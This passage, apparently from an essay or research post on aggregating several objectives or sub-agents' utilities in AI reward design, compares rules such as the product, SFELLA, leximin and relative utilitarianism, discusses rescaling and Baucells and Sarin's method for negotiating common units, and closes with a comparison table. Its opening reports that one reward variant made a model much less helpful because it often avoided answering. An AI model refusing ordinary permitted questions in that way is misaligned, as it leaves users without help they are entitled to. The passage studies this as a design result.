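The win percentages exclude ties. With the logarithm alone, the model became much less helpful, because it often avoided answering. With the double penalty alone, it beat the plain sum on both measures. Most of the improvement may therefore come from giving harmful answers more weight, which is close to a change of unit. The reported comparisons don't include a plain sum with the harmlessness reward doubled throughout, which would have helped separate the effect of the curve from that of the unit. Maura-Rivero and colleagues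 acknowledge that the results are somewhat sensitive to the settings and may not carry over to larger models.

### Where could a common unit come from?

Anyone who replaces the product with one of these curves has to decide how much a point for one sub-agent is worth in points for another. Leaving the units as they happened to be in Sokoban was also a choice, and it put the box in the corner. Relative utilitarianism makes this comparison too, by giving everyone's full range the same value.

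We could instead rescale each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, as Smith and colleagues suggest. This would give rare problems enormous weight. Suppose an agent gets −1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise. If it commits a violation in half of all cases, rescaling turns the −1 into −2, a penalty of about 6.4 under SFELLA. If it does so in one case out of 100, the −1 becomes −100, a penalty of more than 10⁴³.

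If the sub-agents are people, they can negotiate a common unit for their utilities. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) describes a method for people who agree on which outcomes are best and worst. In the paper's example, two people give $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, but the first gives $500 a utility of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.75. If they agree on a joint utility of 0.55 for $500, the first person's utilities get a weight of 0.8 and the second's get 0.2, because 0.55 is four fifths of the way from 0.75 to 0.5.

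That one compromise fixes the pair's other joint utilities. The two people give $200 utilities of 0.2 and 0.4, so their joint utility for it must be 0.24. Baucells and Sarin show that if the pair chose 0.32 instead, they would sometimes jointly prefer a lottery that each of them likes less. A group of n people needs only n − 1 such agreements, because the rates between people's units multiply like exchange rates. If two of Ann's units are worth one of Ben's, and three of Ben's are worth one of Carol's, then six of Ann's are worth one of Carol's.

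The method assumes that every pair can agree and that people are willing to compare their utilities. Moral theories and reward functions can't negotiate, so whoever combines them has to choose the rates and defend them. The last table compares the rules. Its Pareto column refers to outcomes that are certain, and "scale-invariant" means that changing one sub-agent's unit leaves the result unchanged.

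| Rule | Order of the four options | Veto at zero? | Accepts negative scores? | Strong Pareto? | Scale-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Q, then P and R tied, then N | yes | no, it can reverse rankings | no | yes |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | P, Q, R (N has no score) | no | no | yes | no |
| Sum of −exp(−au) | P, Q, N, R at a = 1; Q, P, R, N at a = 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Leximin | Q, P, R, N | partly: P beats R but loses to any all-positive option | yes | yes | no |
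| Kalai–Smorodinsky, without lotteries | Q, then P and R tied (N falls below the baseline) | yes, unless we break ties | no | only if we break ties | yes, but depends on the other options |
| Relative utilitarianism | P, N, Q, R | no | yes | yes | yes, but depends on each sub-agent's best and worst |
| Keeney and Raiffa, k = 0.1 | P, N, Q, R | no | only down to −1/(Kkᵢ) | yes | no |
| SFELLA | P, N, Q, R | no | yes | yes | no |
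| Inada Reward Transformation | P, N, Q, R | no | yes | yes | no |
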